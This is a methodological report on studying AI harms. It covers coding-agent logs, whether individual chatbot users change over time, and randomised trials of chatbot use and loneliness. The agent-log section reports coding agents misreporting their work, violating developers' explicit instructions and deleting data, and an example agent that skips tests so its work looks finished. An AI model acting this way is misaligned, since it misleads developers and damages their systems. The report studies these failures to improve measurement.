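METR and two other outside groups put questions to Anthropic Insights but saw no logs. METR studied about 250,000 Claude Code conversations from April and May 2026. Anthropic chose this period so that METR could compare usage before and after the release of a new Claude model. The sample came from consumer accounts whose owners let Anthropic use their data to improve its models. It excluded Team, Enterprise and API customers, so it probably missed much professional work.

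METR wanted to know how much time coding agents save. In an earlier analysis of transcripts, METR (2026) had divided the estimated time a task would take without AI by the estimated time with it. A task that would take an hour without AI and 20 minutes with Claude has a time savings factor of 3. In the new study, Claude guessed how long each task would have taken without AI, and METR compared that guess with the time the task actually took.

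Early results reported by Anthropic suggest that newer models save more time than older ones. Claude's time estimates also correlated with known completion times from a previous study of developers. But estimates that were always double the true time would correlate perfectly with it, and would double every time savings factor. The comparison between models would still hold in that case, but it could be wrong if users give newer models harder tasks and Claude overestimates those by more. On 2 December 2026, Anthropic's page still listed METR's write-up as unfinished, although the aggregate data are public.

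The same design could address a safety question, such as whether wrongful deletions per session rose or fell after the release. The developer would again have to check whether the tasks had changed.

### What happens before a failure

Because a log records the order of events, researchers can look for actions that tend to precede trouble. Baumann and colleagues examined the last tool call before each interruption. The call that ends Claude Code's planning stage made up 14.7% of these, though it makes up only about 0.1% of all tool calls. Users seem to be most attentive when the agent is about to carry out a plan, which is consistent with their rejecting 39% of plans.

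Tang and colleagues found that problems also tend to recur across sessions. After a session with at least one episode, the next session in the same repository had one 51.9% of the time, compared with 33.6% after a session with none. The first episode may not have caused the second, because some projects are harder than others and some developers complain more readily. In 41% of the episodes where an agent misdiagnosed a technical problem, it had acted before gathering enough information. A developer could use this to write a rule for searching logs, such as one that flags edits to files the agent hadn't opened.

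The study also shows why a rising share of episodes should not be read as a rising rate. Between February 2025 and April 2026, the number of episodes per user message fell, while violations of developers' explicit instructions made up a growing share of them. For example, if episodes fell from 10 to 5 per 100 messages and the share of violations rose from 30% to 40%, violations would fall from 3 to 2 per 100 messages.

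### What the log leaves out

Logs often don't show why an agent did something. Tang and colleagues' classifier couldn't determine the cause in 27% of episodes, and in 48% of those where the agent misreported its work. Nadia's agent may have skipped the three tests to make its work look finished, or it may have assumed they were out of date. The source of an instruction can also be unclear. METR noted that when an agent starts another agent, the messages it writes can look just like a human user's. A check of 100 supposedly human messages from METR's most advanced user found no obvious mistakes, so this may still be a small problem.

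Damage is harder to measure than errors. Tang and colleagues found that 90.5% of episodes led only to extra work or lost trust for the developer, and that just 11 caused hard-to-reverse damage to a system. But the classifier's severity ratings matched the experts' in only 64% of a test sample, and the logs didn't show how 90.7% of the episodes ended, so the count could miss damage that a developer repaired later.

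Agents' work is easier to check in software because programmers keep a history of their code. Baumann and colleagues linked sessions to this history and found that 59.4% of the code that agents wrote made it into what developers saved. A security scanner they ran on the changes found 0.47 new vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines when the agent had written nearly all the code, and 0.12 when humans had written all of it. This doesn't show whether anyone exploited the vulnerabilities, or whether the same people would have written safer code for the same tasks themselves. An agent that sends emails or moves money usually leaves no comparable history for researchers to check.

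Failed sessions can also be missing from the data. The tool behind SWE-chat saves a session only when the developer saves code from it, so work that a developer abandons may never enter the dataset. The recorded sessions had an average success rating of 73 out of 100. Baumann and colleagues calculated that the average would fall to 59 if unrecorded, abandoned sessions made up 20% of the total and scored zero. *AgentLogs* doesn't depend on a logging tool because it collects the logs of agents that run on GitHub itself. It contains about 28.5 million tool calls, but nearly all the sessions come from one product, Copilot's cloud agent.

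Finally, one logged action can include many that aren't logged. If Nadia's agent runs a script that empties a database table and emails a customer, the log may show only "run script, success". The log may also miss human checks, because a company that builds on Claude may review an agent's work in a system Anthropic can't see. Tang and colleagues suggest saving snapshots of a project alongside the log. A snapshot from 14:02 would preserve the contents of "exports_old", but someone would still have to ask Nadia whether she needed them.

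## Do individual users change as they keep using AI?

A company can't tell whether individual users have changed by comparing rates from its March and September traffic, because the two rates cover different groups of people. Suppose that in March, 100 users chat equally often and call the chatbot their only confidant in 2% of their chats. By September, another 100 people have joined who chat just as often but say this in 6% of their chats. The average has doubled to 4%, although no individual user has changed. A change in an average caused by a change in who is included is called a *composition effect*.

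A composition effect can also hide a real change. Suppose 80 of the 100 users in March have a rate of 2% and the other 20 have a rate of 12%, which also averages 4%. If the 20 leave, nobody joins, and the remaining 80 go from 2% to 4%, the average is still 4%, although the rate has doubled for everyone who stayed.

To tell these cases apart, the company has to link each person's conversations and know their dates. The dates matter because two users can have the same count of mentions but different patterns of use. *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) compares a user who mentions signs of depression ten times in one conversation with a user who does so once a week for ten weeks. The first may just be curious about the subject, while the second may be at higher risk.

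### Bing Copilot users in 2024

Most studies that follow individual chatbot users have only a few participants, but Hicke and Tomlinson followed 11,905 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot. Their data began on 1 January 2024 and didn't show when anyone had first used the product. So they removed everyone who appeared in the first three months and treated people who first appeared between April and September as new.

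Most people used Copilot on only a few days, so a simple random sample would have contained few regular users. The researchers instead grouped people by the number of days they had used it, from one to 50 or more, and sampled about 250 from each group. To measure trends in overall traffic, they separately sampled about 1,000 conversations from each day.

They then divided each person's active days into four equal parts and compared the first part with the last. People's messages became 6% to 10% more complex, as measured by sentence length, and task completion rose by 0% to 2%. The corresponding changes in overall traffic were about three times as large, and the differences between occasional and frequent users were about ten times as large. People who went on to use Copilot often were already writing more complex messages in their first conversations.

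The average number of messages per conversation rose by about half across all traffic, but it fell over time among people who used Copilot on 11 to 25 days.

Newcomers explain most of this change in traffic. Hicke and Tomlinson compared people who had used Copilot on only one to four days, and so had little time to change, by when they started. Later starters differed from earlier ones in much the same way as later traffic differed from earlier traffic. An analyst with only the daily samples might have concluded that people were learning to use Copilot for harder tasks, when the change came mostly from different people arriving.

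Habits also seem to form quickly. Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, studied how 7,955 WildChat users worded the opening requests of their conversations. The users settled into a style within about three to five conversations and mostly kept it, but they began to vary their wording again when they switched from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. WildChat's users are unusual, but it is reassuring that two such different datasets both show stable habits.

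Neither study looked for harm. Hicke and Tomlinson measured how much people used Copilot, how complex their messages were, whether they completed their tasks, and the purpose and subject of each conversation. They did not measure whether users became dependent on the chatbot, saw less of other people or grew more certain of a false belief. Colin's increase from 60 messages in his first week to 200 in his fifth would count as heavier use, but so would the same increase from a user who had started writing a novel.

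An average can also miss a large change in a few people. The share of Colin's messages about being followed rose from 5% to 70%. If 7 users in 10,000 changed as much as he did and nobody else changed, the average would rise by 0.0007 × 65, or about 0.05 percentage points. Hicke and Tomlinson acknowledge that users' changes in opposite directions could cancel out. A safety study should therefore also report how many users changed by more than a set amount.

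### The rise in Claude's feedback data

Sharma and colleagues also found that moderate or severe distortion potential, which they call "disempowerment potential", became more common between October 2024 and November 2025. They used conversations that users had rated, because Anthropic keeps these longer than ordinary ones. They classified 563,612 of them, about 43,000 from each full month. They used the same classifier throughout, so a change of classifier can't explain the trend.

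The rise was sharpest around June 2025. Among the circumstances that might make distortion more likely, user vulnerability increased the most. Moderate vulnerability reached about 4% of rated conversations by November. Signs that a user had adopted a false belief reached about 1% in August and then became somewhat less common.

The study did not link conversations by user, so the trend is a series of monthly snapshots. People could have become more dependent on Claude as they used it, or the mix of users could have changed from month to month.

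The researchers checked one version of this explanation, that the subjects people talked to Claude about had changed. High-risk subjects such as mental health and relationships made up a growing share of the rated conversations, and software development a shrinking share. But the rate also rose within the high-risk subjects, so the change in subjects can't explain the whole trend.

A change in which conversations people rate is harder to rule out. Suppose users rate 100 conversations about relationships. Fifty of the ratings are complaints about basic mistakes, in conversations with no disempowerment potential, and 5 of the other 50 conversations have such potential, so the rate is 5%. If a better model halves the number of complaints, the rate becomes 5 out of 75, or 6.7%. That is a rise of a third within a single subject, although neither the users nor the risky conversations have changed.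 In the real data, the share of thumbs-up ratings rose from 75.7% in October 2024 to 83.7% a year later. This could be because complaints about mistakes became rarer, but also because people came to like Claude's replies more.

The rise coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. Because the rise was gradual, Sharma and colleagues conclude that the release can't fully explain it. This argument would be weaker if people moved to the new models at different times, since many sudden changes on different dates would look gradual in the average.

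The table lists the main explanations and how one could test them. More than one may be true.

| Explanation | Data needed | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| People discuss riskier subjects | Rates within narrowly defined subjects | Little or no rise within each subject |
| People rate different conversations | A random sample of all conversations from the same months | No rise in the random sample |
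| Different people use Claude | Rates by the month in which users signed up | Newcomers start at a higher rate, and earlier users stay level |
| People confide more as they get used to Claude | Linked conversations from the same users | The rate rises with months of use, whenever people joined |
| New models respond differently | The same user messages, replayed with old and new models | More disempowerment potential in the new models' replies |
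| People's lives have become harder | Repeated questionnaires | Users report more distress outside the chat |

Sharma and colleagues consider the last explanation unlikely because they would not expect vulnerability in the wider population to follow a clear trend. Anthropic could still do the replay with the rated conversations it has kept. It probably cannot draw a random sample of all conversations from 2024, since it is unlikely to have kept them. The rise is a good reason to keep measuring, but it is weak evidence that individual users changed.

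### What a study needs to follow people

A longitudinal study needs a persistent user identifier, a known start date and records that cover a long enough period. Without a start date, an analyst can't distinguish someone's first week from their hundredth. Hicke and Tomlinson's three-month filter is a reasonable substitute, but someone who used Copilot in autumn 2023 and came back in April would count as a new user.

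Microsoft identified users by their account logins and cookies, small files that a website stores in a person's browser. If a chatbot company relies on cookies and Colin clears his, the data will count him as two users. The first is slightly suspicious of his colleagues and stops chatting, while the second is convinced from his first chat that they are having him followed. Colin's change then looks like a difference between two people, which makes users seem more stable than they are. Multiple accounts cause the same error.

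When people share an account, one person's usage can seem to change when it hasn't. If Colin's sister starts using his account for recipes, his interest in the silver car will seem to fade. Before analysing WildChat, Hicke and Tomlinson removed 3,099 internet addresses that appeared to be shared. These made up 0.2% of the addresses but had 21% of the conversations. The remaining addresses averaged 1.4 conversations each, so most had only one, which is too few to show change.

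People can also remove part of the record themselves. Colin might delete the chats in which the chatbot disagreed with him, or discuss the number plates with a competitor's chatbot instead. To the first company, he would then appear to be losing interest just as his delusion was getting worse.

The most serious problem may be that some people stop using the product. In its Economic Index report *Learning curves*, Anthropic (2026) compared Claude users who had signed up at least six months earlier with more recent ones. Claude judged the longer-term users' conversations successful about 5 percentage points more often. The gap was about 3 points among people doing the same tasks, and 4 when the comparison also accounted for factors such as the model and country. Anthropic suggests that people may learn to use Claude better, but acknowledges that early users may have been more skilled from the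 start and that it couldn't observe people who had quit.

Quitting alone could produce a gap of this size. Suppose 100 people sign up, half of whom succeed in 80% of their conversations and half in 60%, for an average of 70%. If half of the less successful group quits, the remaining 75 people average 73.3%. That is 3.3 points higher than a new group of the same kind, even though no individual's success rate has changed.

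When users leave, the remaining data can bias safety findings in either direction. If people leave because a chatbot harmed them, the remaining users will look healthier. If casual users get bored and leave while dependent ones stay, long-term use will look more harmful than it is. A log also doesn't show why someone left. A person might stop chatting because they have recovered or because they are in hospital. To find out, researchers have to contact people who have left, and some won't answer.

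Surveys can follow people across products, but people drop out of them too. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) analysed 439 people who completed a second survey about their use of social chatbots. Companionship use and self-disclosure persisted between the surveys, but people may still have changed. If three people's scores go from 1, 2 and 3 to 3, 4 and 5, the first survey perfectly predicts the second even though every score rose by two points. Mitchell and colleagues point out that people may also behave differently when they know researchers are watching.

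A change in how someone uses AI may be a warning sign. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), young adults reported on their chatbot use and whether they felt dependent on it. Their answers suggest that frequency of use and changes in behaviour may be better signs of dependence than session length. Dependent participants typically said their use had "increased a lot", while the others typically said it had "increased a little". The difference was fairly small and based on participants' recollections. Still, a company that counts only long sessions would miss someone who went from one short chat a day to twenty.

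Even perfect records would not fully separate the effect of longer use from changes that affect everyone. Suppose people who joined in January have a rate of 2% that month and 4% in July. They have had six more months of use, but the company may also have changed its model. Comparing them with people who joined in July helps only if the two groups were similar to begin with. More data of the same kind won't solve this, because the three quantities are always linked:

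months of use = current month − joining month

Sudden events can help show whether longer use explains a change. If the rate jumps on the day of a model release, both for people who joined last week and for people who joined a year ago, longer use is unlikely to be the cause.

### Why cluster summaries can't follow anyone

Anthropic draws a new random sample from a different period for each outside study that uses Insights. Suppose a company samples 250,000 of 500 million conversations (an invented total), or 1 in 2,000. If a user had 40 conversations in that period, the sample would have about a 2% chance of including at least one of them and about a 1 in 5,000 chance of including two or more. Even if it included two, the published summaries would not show that they came from the same person. A second study a month later would almost certainly include none of that user's conversations.

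Anthropic argues that combining several studies would not help someone re-identify users, because each study has its own sample and period. It says it would reconsider its privacy analysis if it ever supported longitudinal research. Because the samples are separate, METR's comparison of Claude Code before and after a model release can't show whether the same developers changed.

A company could still follow a group with new samples by drawing one each month from people who signed up in January and comparing it with samples from people who signed up later. In the example with 100 newcomers, this would show that the original users stayed at 2% and the newcomers raised the average. Anthropic already separates users by sign-up date in its Economic Index, so it could probably do the same for disempowerment potential. The comparison would not correct for people who leave, and would miss a few users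 like Colin if most of the group stayed the same.

Anthropic has also begun to link some records. According to the privacy page for Anthropic Interviewer, a programme that interviews Claude users, the company may analyse a person's answers from several studies together to see how their views change, and may combine those answers with aggregated summaries of that person's usage. But researchers need linked records of individual use to find the few people who change as much as Colin did. OpenAI has used such records to track heavy users of ChatGPT's voice feature for three months.

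## Does using AI cause the harm?

Someone may grow lonelier in the same months that they start using a chatbot more. The chatbot may be taking up evenings they used to spend with friends. Or they may have turned to the chatbot for company because they were already lonely, which would be *reverse causation*. A divorce may also have caused both, which would make it a *confounder*, an outside factor that makes two things rise together even if neither affects the other.

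Confounding alone can create a large gap in loneliness between heavy and light chatbot users. Suppose 200 of 1,000 users have recently divorced. Of those 200, 50% use a chatbot heavily and 60% are lonely. Of the other 800, 10% use it heavily and 20% are lonely. Suppose also that the chatbot has no effect on loneliness, so heavy and light users within each group are equally lonely. Then 76 of the 180 heavy users are lonely (42%), compared with 204 of the 820 light users (25%). An analyst who knew which users had divorced could compare heavy and light users within each group, but usage logs seldom include that information.

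### What linked surveys add

A questionnaire can measure an outcome outside the chat, such as how often someone sees friends. If researchers ask before and after a period of use, they also get a starting level. Colin agreed on 6 March that he had people he could talk to and disagreed on 3 April, so a lack of such people probably didn't start his nightly chats. But an illness that began in February could still have caused both the chats and his isolation. Adjusting for the starting level doesn't remove bias from a confounder that keeps acting or appears during the period.

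Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults in four countries for a year and surveyed them four times, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*. When they measured loneliness with a single question about emotional isolation, increased social use of chatbots predicted increased loneliness. When they used a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use didn't significantly predict a loss of connection. Folk and Dunn call their analysis exploratory and urge caution about both results.

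*Living with AI Companions* surveyed 1,182 users of the companion app Character.AI and reached 439 of them (37%) again about a year later. Heavier use at the start had no direct association with later well-being once the analysis accounted for starting well-being. The association was indirect, through people who were still heavy users at the second survey and who also spent less time with others in person. But the second survey measured use, social life and well-being at the same time. Someone whose closest friend had moved away between the surveys might see fewer people, chat more and feel worse, which would fit the same pattern.

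Researchers can link surveys to usage without the developer's help. *Safety Nudges* (2026) had participants install a tool that sent their chatbot conversations and usage information to the researchers during a two-week study. A developer can link the two for far more people, and the best-known example comes from OpenAI.

### OpenAI's records of heavy voice users

Phang and colleagues, working with the MIT Media Lab, ran about 36 million automated classifications on more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations. (OpenAI described this as an analysis of nearly 40 million interactions, apparently counting the classifications.) Five of the 25 classifiers checked for broad themes in a conversation, such as loneliness or dependence. The other 20 checked for specific cues, such as the assistant calling the user by a pet name, and ran only if a related theme was present.

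The study focused on Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people talk to ChatGPT aloud. Anyone who was among the 1,000 people who sent the most voice messages on any one day counted as a "power user" for the rest of the study. The "control users" were a random sample of the feature's other users. The study could therefore compare heavy use with ordinary use, but not with no use.

OpenAI followed about 6,000 heavy users over three months, after removing people who spoke mostly in other languages. Most triggered most classifiers in fewer than 1% of their conversations, while a few triggered some classifiers in more than half. For each person with at least 14 days of use, the researchers fitted a straight line to the daily share of conversations with a given cue. Most lines were flat or sloped downwards, but a few rose, and Colin's would have risen steeply.

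Phang and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't tell whether ChatGPT or events in people's lives caused the increases. The cause of the decreases is also unclear. People entered the group on a day of extreme use, and for some that day may have fallen in an unusually bad week. Their emotional cues would then have become rarer as life returned to normal, even if ChatGPT had no effect.

The November 2024 survey received 1,743 responses from heavy users and 2,333 from control users. Heavy users were slightly more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend and to find a change in its voice or personality distressing, but the two groups answered similarly overall. People who called ChatGPT a friend also had more emotional cues in their conversations, which is useful evidence that the classifiers detect something users recognise in themselves. This comparison covers only about 400 people, roughly a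 tenth of the respondents, because it required a completed survey and mostly English conversations. The survey was also run only once, so there is no baseline for measuring whether users' answers changed.

Selection bias is also a concern, because people could ignore the survey. Suppose 20% of heavy users and 20% of light users consider a chatbot their friend. If 30% of the heavy users who consider it a friend answer the survey, and 10% of everyone else does, then 43% of the heavy users who respond will call it a friend, compared with 20% of the light users. The survey would show a link between heavy use and seeing the chatbot as a friend that doesn't exist among users as a whole.

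### What the OpenAI and MIT trial randomised

A randomised trial deals with confounding by assigning people to groups at random. Divorced people and people with an illness like Colin's should then be about equally common in every group, and the same should be true of confounders the researchers never thought to measure.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) describes the trial that accompanied OpenAI's analysis. The researchers recruited 2,539 people, of whom 981 completed the 28 days and earned $100 each. Each participant received a ChatGPT account and had to use it for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned participants to nine groups, one for each combination of three versions of ChatGPT (text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice) and three kinds of daily task (personal questions, practical questions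 or no set topic).

Comparing these groups tests the causal effect of the assigned conditions. In their revised analysis, Fang and colleagues found no statistically significant effect on loneliness, socialising with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use, meaning any differences were small enough that they could plausibly be due to chance.

Accounts of the trial from March 2025 reported a different result. The first analysis found that people with either voice were less lonely and less dependent than those who typed, "when controlling for usage duration". But people decided how long to use ChatGPT after learning which version they had, so controlling for duration can undo the randomisation. Suppose the engaging voice draws lonely people into hour-long conversations and everyone else talks to it for five minutes. Among people who talked for an hour, the analysis would then compare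 lonely users of the engaging voice with whoever talks to a neutral voice for that long, and these may be very different people.

The more alarming findings were correlations. People who chose to use ChatGPT more had worse outcomes, whichever group they were in. Time spent using it correlated at −0.217 with the change in socialising, so it accounted for less than 5% of the variation between people. Those who socialised less at the start also later used ChatGPT slightly more, which is consistent with reverse causation. According to MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI study finds links between ChatGPT use and loneliness*, Fang was wary of people concluding that more use necessarily does harm.

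On average, participants were less lonely after four weeks but also socialised less. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so we can't tell whether ChatGPT caused either change. Phang and colleagues say they would include such a group if they ran the trial again. The trial first measured emotional dependence and problematic use at the end of week one, so the starting level includes any effect from the first few days. Also, 61% of the recruits didn't finish. If people who disliked one version were more likely to leave, the remaining groups were no longer fully comparable.

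Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, studied the same 981 people again and found that daily conversations had shifted their preferences towards AI and away from humans for talking about personal issues, but only when the conversations turned personal. This finding is causal if it compares the randomly assigned topic groups, but it is another correlation if it compares people by how personal their own conversations became.

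Their separate experiments raise a problem for all such trials. Participants first chose whether to discuss an emotional experience with a person or an AI, and were then randomly assigned to one or the other. AI support was rated higher than human support only among participants who had chosen an AI. A trial that assigns a chatbot to everyone includes people who would never have chosen one, so its average may miss an effect on those who do.

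### Trials since the OpenAI and MIT study

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 participants either to chat with the companion app Replika for ten minutes a day for 21 days or to play word games. The OpenAI and MIT study had no such comparison group without a chatbot. The chatbot had no significant overall effect on social health or relationships. People who saw Replika as more human reported a greater impact on their social lives, but how human it seemed was not randomised, so that perception may not have caused the difference.

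A trial this small would miss most plausible effects. Researchers usually aim for 80% *power*, meaning an 80% chance of detecting an effect of a given size if it exists. For a difference of d standard deviations between two groups, each group needs about

n = 15.7 / d²

people. With about 90 per group, d is about 0.4, which would be a large effect for ten minutes of chatting. Detecting an effect of 0.1 takes about 1,570 people per group. Here a starting level helps a second time. If people's scores before and after have a correlation of 0.8, adjusting for the first score cuts the requirement by 64%, to about 565.

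*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger trial, run for Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute. The researchers altered the internal activity of an open model, Llama 3.1, to create five versions, ranging from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. For four weeks, 2,028 British adults each talked to one version every weekday about either emotional topics or politics.

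The warmer versions increased attachment. On a scale of 0 to 100, people's sadness when conversations ended was 6 points higher than with the colder versions, and their intention to seek AI companionship in future was 5.8 points higher. But warmth had no discernible effect on emotional health (95% interval −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations) or social health (−0.02 to 0.10). These intervals are narrow enough to make a large average effect unlikely. Discussing emotional topics led to slightly worse emotional health than discussing political ones, by 0.06 standard deviations.

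Kirk and colleagues also compared these people with 1,506 others who had talked to the AI only once. The odds of choosing to say goodbye to the AI were twice as high among those who had talked to it for a month. But the researchers hadn't randomly assigned people to the two studies, so they don't treat this comparison as causal.

In August 2026, *Optimising for Flourishing* noted that few studies had compared chatbot use with abstaining. That November, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*. They recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and blocked their access to more than thirty AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. The one-day group also knew it was giving something up, which should reduce differences due to expectations.

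Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group, which would move an average person from the 50th percentile of loneliness to about the 46th. The two-week group also saw more people in person and felt better supported, while their working hours, emotional state and broader well-being didn't change significantly. Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for productivity, and only 3.2% of the conversations they shared concerned relationships or personal reflection. Some wrote that they had asked friends or colleagues questions they would normally have asked an AI. So a chatbot might make people lonelier without acting as a companion, and classifiers that look for emotional cues would miss this.

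The trial also bears on the OpenAI and MIT correlations between heavy use and loneliness. If heavy use makes people lonely, heavy users should gain the most from stopping, but Zhao and colleagues did not find that people with more daily hours of use gained more. People who had had an account for longer did gain more. The daily hours were self-reported and the test could easily have missed a modest difference, but the result gives some reason to think that the correlations reflect differences in who uses AI heavily rather than an effect of heavy use.

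The loneliness result is fairly fragile. Its p-value was 0.028, but the researchers had named two main outcomes in advance, and a strict correction for testing both would have required 0.025. The difference was larger two weeks after the trial, at 0.16 standard deviations, but only 66% of the one-day group responded at that point, compared with 76% of the two-week group. The trial also admitted only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which would probably have excluded Colin.

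The follow-up shows why usage records are worth linking even in a trial. The two-week group reported using AI considerably less than the other group, but ChatGPT metadata from the 326 people who shared it showed no significant difference between the groups in messages sent or time spent. From the questionnaire alone, the researchers might have concluded that a break changes people's habits.

| Trial | People and length | What chance decided | Loneliness or social health |
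|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | 981, 28 days | Text or voice; type of daily task | No significant effect |
| Guingrich and Graziano | 183, 21 days | Replika or word games | No significant effect |
| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028, four weeks | Warm or cold AI; emotional or political topics | No discernible effect of warmth |
| Zhao and colleagues | 625, two weeks | 14 days or one day without AI | Less loneliness after 14 days |

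The last result doesn't contradict the others, because each trial tested a different change. Making a chatbot warmer may have little effect on a person's social life even if having one at all has some effect. Research on companion apps is harder to reconcile. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026) found that an AI companion relieved loneliness about as well as interacting with another person. That relief may fade, though. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, warmer versions improved people's mood during conversations, but the benefit shrank over the month.

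Apps designed for mental health are a separate case. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) tested an app called Flourish on students for six weeks and found some benefit to positive mood compared with a control group. The analysis included everyone assigned to the app, whether or not they used it (*intention to treat*), so the result doesn't depend on who was keen enough to continue. *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI* (2026) followed 1,284 new users of another app, Ash, and linked their answers at the start and after four weeks to their use of the app. It had no comparison group, and many users would probably have improved anyway, because people often look for help when they feel at their worst.

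### Why rare harms need a developer's platform

Loneliness is common enough to study with a few hundred people. Suppose instead that a developer wants to test a safeguard against suicidal crises. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users send messages with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and the developer hopes to reduce this to 0.10%. The number of people needed in each group is

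n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and 0.84 sets the power at 80%. With p₁ = 0.0015 and p₂ = 0.0010, each group needs about 78,000 people. Groups of that size would have about 117 and 78 cases. The difference of 39 is just large enough to detect reliably, because chance alone would typically shift it by about 14. For a common outcome that falls from 15% to 10%, about 680 people per group would be enough.

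The OpenAI and MIT trial would have contained one or two such cases among all 981 participants. Paying 157,000 people $100 each would cost $15.7 million. Classifier errors would increase the number of people needed. If 0.1% of users in both groups triggered false alarms, each group would need about 141,000 people. Academic trials can therefore test effects on common outcomes such as loneliness or attachment, but testing a safeguard against a rare crisis requires an experiment on a developer's platform. When ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, 157,000 people were about one user in 5,000.

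Recruiting people at higher risk would reduce the number of participants needed. If 5% of a group would otherwise have a crisis, detecting a one-third reduction takes about 2,250 people in each arm. But usually only the developer can find these people, and the result might not apply to people at lower risk.

Companies already run experiments of this size for commercial reasons. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025) reports on an online retailer that gave randomly chosen shoppers access to AI features. Its test of a customer service chatbot included 44,000 people, and a test of AI-written product descriptions included nearly 4.8 million. The retailer could measure its main outcome, sales, from its own records. A chatbot company has no record of whether Colin went to work, so it would also need to survey people in both groups.

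### Learning from a developer's own changes

A *random feature rollout* is the most reliable of these designs. A company that plans to release a safeguard to everyone can randomly choose who gets it first, then compare the two groups before the rest receive it. This assumes that people stay in their group and that one group doesn't affect the other. These assumptions could fail if two people share an account. The company must also measure both groups the same way. Phang and colleagues note that a model's personality can affect classifiers that judge its replies, so a warmer model might seem to have more emotional users when only its own wording has changed. Labeling users' messages instead would be safer, and surveying users would be safer still.

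The effect of a new feature is much harder to detect when few people use it. If one in five people who are offered a break reminder turn it on, the difference between the groups will be a fifth of the effect on those who use it, and the experiment will need about 25 times as many people as it would if everyone turned it on.

Randomising a safeguard is also easier to defend than randomising a suspected harm. Phang and colleagues believe that users should know about and opt into any experiment on emotional well-being. If 1% of those invited agreed, recruiting 157,000 volunteers would require inviting 15.7 million people. The result would apply to the kind of person who volunteers, but not necessarily to other users.

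Many releases reach users in stages without any randomisation. Mistral, a French AI company, began moving accounts to a new version of its chatbot on 14 September 2026. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) was asking the chatbot the same questions every day when its account moved about two weeks later. After the move, the chatbot's comments became roughly three times as long, and its stated confidence in its ratings of presidential actions fell from 4.05 to 2.92. Otherwise similar users were therefore probably talking to chatbots that behaved quite differently for a while, and Mistral should know when each account moved.

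Researchers can analyse a staggered release with *difference-in-differences*, which compares the change in one group with the change in another over the same period. Suppose Colin's chatbot company releases a more cautious model in Ireland on 1 March and in Britain on 1 April. During March, the share of users who mention missing work because they fear colleagues falls from 2.0% to 1.7% in Ireland and from 2.4% to 2.3% in Britain. The estimated effect is Ireland's fall of 0.3 percentage points minus Britain's fall of 0.1, which is a fall of 0.2 points. Britain's higher starting rate doesn't affect this estimate, and neither does anything that changed the rate equally in both countries.

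This method depends on the assumption that the two rates would have moved in parallel without the release. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) used it to study an AI writing tool that a petition website had launched in the United States, Britain and Canada. The comparison country was Australia, where the study found that petitions had followed similar trends before the launch. Similar past trends support the assumption, but a separate event in one country just after the release could still break it. The assumption would also fail if a company released a safeguard first where complaints were rising. For rare harms, the method usually needs even more people than a random rollout, because it combines four uncertain rates instead of two.

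In a *model withdrawal*, a company removes a model that people chose to use. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) recounts that OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default model in August 2025, then temporarily restored it for paying users after protests. According to a notice listed in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), OpenAI announced on 29 January 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT. An analyst could compare how former GPT-4o users and users of other models changed after GPT-4o was removed, or compare free users in August 2025 with the paying users who regained access.

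These comparisons assume that the groups would otherwise have followed similar paths, that people didn't change their behaviour before the announced date, and that those who quit ChatGPT in response don't distort the result. They also assume that losing the model has no effect of its own, which is clearly false here. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) describes users who wrote about GPT-4o as if someone had taken a trusted colleague away. If their distress rose the following week, GPT-4o may have been good for them, or they may have become dependent on it and been grieving. Measuring their distress again months later would help distinguish these explanations, provided the researchers could also reach the people who had quit. A company could improve the comparison by retiring a model on randomly chosen dates for different users, although those who lost it first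 would have the added grievance that others still had it.

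## What can complaints and outside observations establish?

Staged rollouts and linked surveys usually need a developer's help. People can write to a regulator or notice something odd on a public website without that help and without seeing any logs.

One authentic case is enough to establish that a product can do something, but someone has to check that the case happened as described before anyone relies on it. Even a large number of cases can't establish how often this happens or whether it caused what followed, so those questions require other data.

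| Evidence | What it can establish | What it needs before anyone relies on it |
|---|---|---|
| In-product rating | Whether the user liked the reply at the time | The conversation, and the share of users who leave ratings |
| Complaint to a regulator | That someone blames a product for a harm | The dated chat log, and a record of the harm from another source |
| Entry in an incident database | That someone has published an account of an event | The original account, correct dates and a check for duplicates |
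| Researcher's flaw report | That a system can fail in a particular way | The exact prompts, model version and settings, and the number of attempts |
| Court filing | What one side alleges, sometimes with records nobody else has seen | The full records behind the excerpts, and the other side's answer |
| Public trace | That someone or something was active on a site | The site's own logs, and evidence of who ran the system |

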